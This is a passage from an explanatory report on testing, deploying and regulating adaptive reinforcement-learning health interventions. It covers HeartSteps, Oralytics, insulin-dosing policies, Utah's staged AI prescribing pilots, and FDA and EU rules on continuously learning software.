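3. Run the original algorithm on these simulated participants for the full length of the trial, and repeat this hundreds of times.
4. Compare the real trend with the simulated ones. If the algorithm often "discovers" an equally strong effect where none exists, the real discovery is probably chance.

They applied it to a later HeartSteps trial, in which a separate bandit learned for each of 91 people with high blood pressure. For 18 of the 63 people with enough data, the program predicted on at least 90% of days that a suggestion would help, or on at least 90% that it would not. This pattern looks like personalisation but could have arisen by chance, because about 20% of the simulated trials, in which suggestions had no effect, had a more extreme number of such people.

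The result was different for the direction of the predictions. The program predicted that suggestions would help 17 of the 18 people, and none of the 500 simulated trials produced that many such predictions. Chance mostly produced the opposite prediction, probably because the algorithm subtracted a penalty for the burden of each message and so leaned against sending when it found no benefit. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the 18 people one at a time, the pattern held for 13 of them.

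The test also showed which information was worth using. For 39 of 60 people, the program's predictions depended consistently on how variable their recent walking had been at that time of day, far more people than in any simulation. The predictions depended consistently on engagement with the app for 4 of 43 people, fewer than in simulations where engagement had no real effect. The team had expected engagement to be useful, so it has reason to redefine that feature before the next trial.

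### What Oralytics learned

Trella and colleagues used the same method on Oralytics. They examined 16 states, one for each combination of morning or evening, poor or good recent brushing, fewer or more prompts recently, and whether the person had opened the app the day before. For each state, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that state. They describe three of the results in detail.

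| State | What the algorithm appeared to learn | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, about 28 seconds of brushing, prompts at 20% of recent times, app not opened | Prompts help | Real |
| Morning, about 100 seconds of brushing, prompts at 45% of recent times, app opened | Prompts don't help | Real |
| Morning, about 28 seconds of brushing, prompts at 45% of recent times, app not opened | Prompts help | Probably chance |

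In the third state, the estimate rose through the trial, but the simulated trials produced very similar rises. Without the test, most readers of the graph would have taken the rise for learning, and the team might have designed the next version around an effect that did not exist.

The first two results are more convincing. They also cast doubt on the starting policy's assumption that prompts work better for people who opened the app the day before. In the main trial, the algorithm found a benefit from prompts in a state where people had not opened the app and none in a state where they had. The two states also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how app use changes the effect of prompts.

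The conclusion that prompts don't help also needs careful interpretation. The second state is close to the point where the designers' penalty for frequent prompts begins, so the algorithm may have learned partly from that penalty and not only from how people brushed.

The test depends on the simulation being realistic, and examining 16 states makes it more likely that at least one will look extreme by chance. A team can reduce that risk by specifying, before the trial begins, which states it will examine and how extreme a result must be to count. REINFORCE could have run a similar simulation test by rerunning its program on simulated patients who ignore every text and checking whether the messages still appeared to explain 40% of the variation in adherence.

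A policy that has learned something true may still not have helped patients much. For example, a program can correctly find that evening prompts work for poor brushers and still add only a second or two to the average session. The second Oralytics trial can show whether the whole system improves brushing, but it has no group that gets prompts at random times, so it will not show whether the algorithm's timing is better than random timing.

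## When is a policy ready for wider use?

If the second Oralytics trial goes well, the app will go next to ordinary dental patients, without a research team checking a dashboard every day. A policy is ready for that step when its benefits are likely to continue in those conditions and someone will notice if they don't.

Few hospital systems have got far enough for this question to arise. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) searched for randomised trials up to November 2025 and found ten, with about 100,000 patients. Only five of the ten tested AI. In eight trials, the system improved at least one measure of the process of care, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse. That is a lenient standard, because a trial can measure many such things. Two systems, a model that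 predicts sepsis and an early-warning system, reduced deaths. Both alert staff to danger and leave the treatment to them, so their success is weak evidence for a policy that recommends doses.

Munoz and colleagues also found that reports often gave incomplete details of the algorithm's version. Without those details, a hospital that wants to buy a system cannot tell whether it is getting the version that worked in the trial.

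### What changes after the pilot

The same policy can cause more harm when it treats a different mix of patients. Suppose an insulin policy causes severe hypoglycaemia in 0.5% of patients with healthy kidneys and in 5% of those with weak kidneys, who clear insulin more slowly. The overall rate would be 0.95% in a pilot where 10% of patients have weak kidneys, but 2.3% on a ward where 40% do.

Those patients will also have less supervision. In the RL-DITR trial, staff checked glucose seven times a day, but a surgical ward may check less often. A routine messaging service has to pay somebody to check the dashboard every day, as the Oralytics staff did.

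The surrounding software changes too. Suppose people who average 5,600 steps a day get a new activity tracker that counts 10% more steps. Their recorded average rises by 560 steps, nearly twice the first-month gain from PEARL's program compared with sending no messages. A frozen policy would classify some inactive people as active, and in a before-and-after comparison the increase would look like an effect of the app.

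Pilots are also short compared with routine use. Participants used Oralytics for ten weeks and RL-DITR for up to five days. PEARL's advantage over random messages had shrunk by the second month, and effects in the second year are unknown.

Clinicians change as well. In the simulated ward, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations. If a hospital receives 10,000 recommendations a year and 2% are unsafe, doctors who stop 83% of the unsafe ones will let about 34 through. If years of mostly good advice make them less watchful and they stop only half, they will let 100 through.

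High adoption also makes a policy harder to improve over time. Doctors in the iNCDSS trial accepted 98.9% of the program's insulin doses. After a few years at that rate, a hospital's records would contain hardly any other doses, so developers could not use the records to learn whether different doses would be better.

### Freeze the policy or let it keep learning?

When a trial of an online policy ends, the team has to decide whether to freeze the latest version for release or let the policy keep learning. Freezing makes testing much easier, because every hospital gets the same version and engineers investigating a fault don't have to check whether a recent update caused it.

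The trial's average result does not apply to the latest version of the policy, because most participants never used that version. The team can estimate its effect from the recorded probability of each treatment choice or, for a drug, freeze that version and test it in a new trial.

A frozen policy gradually goes out of date, but continued learning helps less than one might expect. After two years of steady use, a program that refits its model to its full history gives the latest four weeks less than 4% of the weight. Discarding old data would give recent data more weight but make the estimates noisier.

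A program also cannot adapt to every change by learning. Gazi and colleagues point out that within a few years the variables can change, as well as the relationships between them. A program can adjust the weight it gives to step counts, but people have to add a new sensor to its state or correct a poor reward. Gazi and colleagues therefore describe a repeating cycle in which a program learns while in use, and researchers analyse its data offline and then release a redesigned version. The stages can overlap, because researchers can study the data up to one date while the program continues to run.

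For most health policies, periodic updates are better than freezing the policy permanently or letting it learn continuously. Patients get a fixed version for some months, and its successor has to pass tests before release. Developers can keep a little randomisation in the fixed version to check that its actions still work.

At scale, that check needs very little randomisation. The standard error of a prompt's estimated effect is roughly

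σ / √(nπ(1 − π))

where n is the number of decisions, π the probability of a prompt, and σ the noise, about 62 seconds in Oralytics. With 25 participants, 350 decisions a week and π = 0.2, the standard error is 8.3 seconds, too large to detect anything useful in a week. With 5,000 users and 70,000 decisions, it falls to 1.1 seconds even at π = 0.05. A released app could therefore withhold only one promising prompt in 20 and still find out within weeks if prompts had stopped working.

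### Carrying data from one trial into the next

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* shows how a team can reuse data without freezing the whole policy. It describes the program for ADAPT, a trial of activity suggestions that the researchers planned to begin in autumn 2026. The program decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to send a suggestion. Its reward comes from a weekly survey of how the person feels about being active. Over 36 weeks, the program makes up to 432 decisions for each participant but receives at most 36 rewards, and some people will skip surveys. Each participant also has a separate policy, so the program cannot make up for the shortage of rewards by pooling participants' data.

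Data from an earlier micro-randomised trial fill part of the gap. The team used them to set the program's starting estimates, to build a simulator for comparing candidate algorithms, and to model how suggestions affect people's sense that the program is useful, which tends to fall when messages become a burden.

During the trial, the program will update most of its estimates every Monday night, but its model of burden will stay fixed. The evidence on burden is weak and sparse, so relearning that model for each person would mostly add noise. The program can still use each person's survey answers and app use to revise its estimate of how useful that person finds the program.

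This division is sensible because the program learns where each person provides enough data and relies on the earlier trial elsewhere. But an error in the fixed part will last for the whole 36 weeks. If the new participants tire of suggestions sooner than the earlier ones did, the program may keep sending too many. The simulator will not expose that error in advance, because the simulator is based on the same earlier trial.

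### Autonomy in stages

A team can also release a policy gradually, letting it do more without approval as evidence accumulates. The pace should depend on how independently the program acts and how much damage an error would do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) reports that a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussion paper on generative AI includes the same two considerations. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach.

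In a one-year pilot that began on 5 October 2026, Utah is giving an AI prescriber more autonomy in stages. The AI, from the company Nolla Health, prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with mild to moderate acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For about the next 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it prescribes. After that, physicians check only a sample. No report describes the system as reinforcement learning, but it resembles a policy with a short list of actions. It can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

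Accounts of the physician reviews differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports review by one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's post, describes two physicians independently reviewing each prescription in the first stage and reviews at least once a week in the second. In the third, it describes review of a 10% sample each month and of every case with a side effect. To move to the next stage, the program needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

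The numbers are large enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones.

| Patients harmed | Chance of at least one case in 100 patients | Chance of at least one case in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

These chances also assume that someone reports the harm and recognises the cause. Patients' weekly check-ins should help. The plan is reasonable for topical acne treatment, because serious harm is rare and physicians know the products well. For insulin, the same sample size would be far too small, and a review a week later would come too late.

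The 95% agreement rule stops a poor program fairly reliably but can still pass a slightly substandard one. If physicians would agree with 90% of the program's prescriptions in the long run, it has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If they would agree with 93%, the chance is 29%. Agreement also measures only physicians' opinions, so it doesn't show how patients' skin changed.

In the third stage, a 10% random sample can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the program issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are seriously wrong. The sample has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of containing none of the five. Physicians would find more of these errors by also reviewing the cases most likely to go wrong, such as those with unusual combinations of answers on the intake form.

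A team has to decide in advance whose opinion counts as agreement, because that choice can change whether a program passes. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals over the first five months and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* Under a 95% rule, the program would fail by the first figure and pass by the second.

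Other trials should copy the way Doctronic applies its stages separately to each class of drug. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must review the program's first 250 renewals in a class before it can renew drugs in that class on its own. A good record with blood-pressure tablets therefore doesn't allow it to renew antidepressants on its own.

Staging works only if the program in the third stage is essentially the one physicians reviewed in the first. An online policy that updates weekly may have changed dozens of times by then. Utah's licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, partly because nobody had told the board about the agreement beforehand. Michelle Mello of Stanford, cited by TechTarget, warns that after a tool is accepted, its vendor may make significant changes without the same scrutiny. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial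 intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says that he hopes to include patients from the age of 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. The program's record in treating adults' acne should not be grounds for giving it the same freedom in either of these uses.

### US rules on software that changes

Utah permitted both products under agreements that its Department of Commerce describes as temporary relief from regulation, not an endorsement, so the permission does not show that either product is safe. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the acne program is a medical device that needs FDA review.

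A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specified changes in advance. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The plans are optional, and the guidance is not legally binding.

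This approach covers weekly learning. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance explicitly includes "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically. But the manufacturer has to set performance criteria in advance and show that each change meets them. If it doesn't follow the plan, it generally can't legally sell the changed device.

Oralytics would not fit this scheme without changes, because it put each new policy into use without first testing it against such criteria. To fit, it would need to test each refitted policy automatically before release and keep the old policy if the new one failed. Keeping the old policy would not breach the plan, since the FDA does not treat choosing not to make a planned change as a deviation.

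The harder problem is finding data for that test. The FDA wants test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from other sites. An app could keep a fifth of its clinics out of the weekly learning and use their patients for testing. With 5,000 users, that would provide about 14,000 decisions a week, enough for a useful check, but with 25 users it would provide only 70. Even 14,000 decisions would not reveal rare injuries, so for a drug the weekly test would have to rely on signs such as dangerous recommendations in standard cases.

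The plan should also limit the total change across updates. If each weekly update raises the average insulin dose by 2%, every new version looks almost the same as the last, but after a year the dose is 2.8 times what it was (1.02⁵²). Each version should therefore be compared with the one the FDA originally authorised, as well as with the previous week's.

The guidance also recommends that labels describe the changes made, the data behind them and current performance. This is practical for two or three releases a year, but few doctors would read 52 notices a year. A label could, however, describe the learning procedure and its limits and link to a version history.

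A plan for weekly updates therefore seems possible for a low-risk app that learns within narrow bounds. It would be much harder to justify for insulin or sepsis, and the FDA encourages manufacturers of high-risk devices to discuss their plans early. Some health apps may not need a plan, because US law excludes certain software from the definition of a device. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to assess and monitor generative AI devices, but its discussion paper is not a rule, and a simple contextual bandit is not generative AI.

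### EU rules on software that changes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a similar provision. The Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an independent body has to certify the device. When a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", so they do not require a new assessment. A weekly update could avoid reassessment in this way if the provider had specified its limits.

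The Act also requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs distort the data it learns from. This requirement applies to a messaging program that stops contacting some people and then has no data on whether they would respond.

The Act as adopted applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In the meantime, the EU's existing rules on medical devices require manufacturers to tell their certifying body about planned substantial changes so that it can assess them. For a policy that updates every week, the main question is which changes count as substantial, and that again depends on how tightly the manufacturer has bounded the learning.

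### When to move forward, pause or go back

Even when a regulator permits a hospital to use a policy, the hospital must still decide how much autonomy to give it. The hospital should write down its own criteria for that decision before the results arrive. The criteria below are an example for an insulin policy, and their limits are illustrative, not an established standard.

| Present use | Move forward if | Pause if | Go back if |
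|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, and a doctor approves every dose | No severe hypoglycaemia in 300 patients, and experts judge fewer than 1% of recommendations unsafe, including those that doctors refused | Any severe hypoglycaemia follows an accepted dose | Unsafe recommendations exceed 1%: return to shadow mode |
| Several hospitals, with random assignment to the policy or ordinary care | Time in range and time below it are both noninferior, with no sign of harm in patients with weak kidneys | One hospital's results are much worse than the others' | Low glucose is more common than under ordinary care: return to one hospital |
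| The program changes doses by up to 10% alone, and a doctor reviews them daily | Doctors reverse fewer than 1% of changes and still catch planted errors in simulation | The laboratory or records software changes | Severe hypoglycaemia exceeds the agreed limit: doctors approve every dose again |

A hospital should require much stronger evidence to give the program more freedom than to return to doctors' approval, because wrongly giving it more freedom may injure patients, while returning to approval unnecessarily loses some time.

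The limit for going back needs to account for repeated checks, because a hospital will check it every month once the policy is in routine use. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients a month and expects severe hypoglycaemia in 1% of them, or two a month. If it goes back whenever there are six or more cases in a month, it will do so wrongly in about 1.7% of months. Twenty hospitals using this rule would have about four false alarms a year between them. If the true rate tripled, the rule would have only a 55% chance of detecting the increase in the first month. Hospitals should therefore combine their counts, which would reveal a faulty update much sooner than any of them could alone.

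A hospital can return to its ordinary protocol only if its staff can still manage without the program. Doctors who have accepted the program's doses for three years may be slow and unsure when they have to choose doses themselves. The hospital could switch the program off for a day every few months, with notice, so that staff can practise the ordinary protocol and managers can check whether that protocol still works.

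The main reason to stop using a learned policy for messages is usually that it doesn't help. A released app can keep checking this by sending a small group of users random messages from the same bank, as DIAMANTE and PEARL did. If the learned choices show no advantage after a year, the service should switch to a fixed schedule, which costs less to run and requires less user data.
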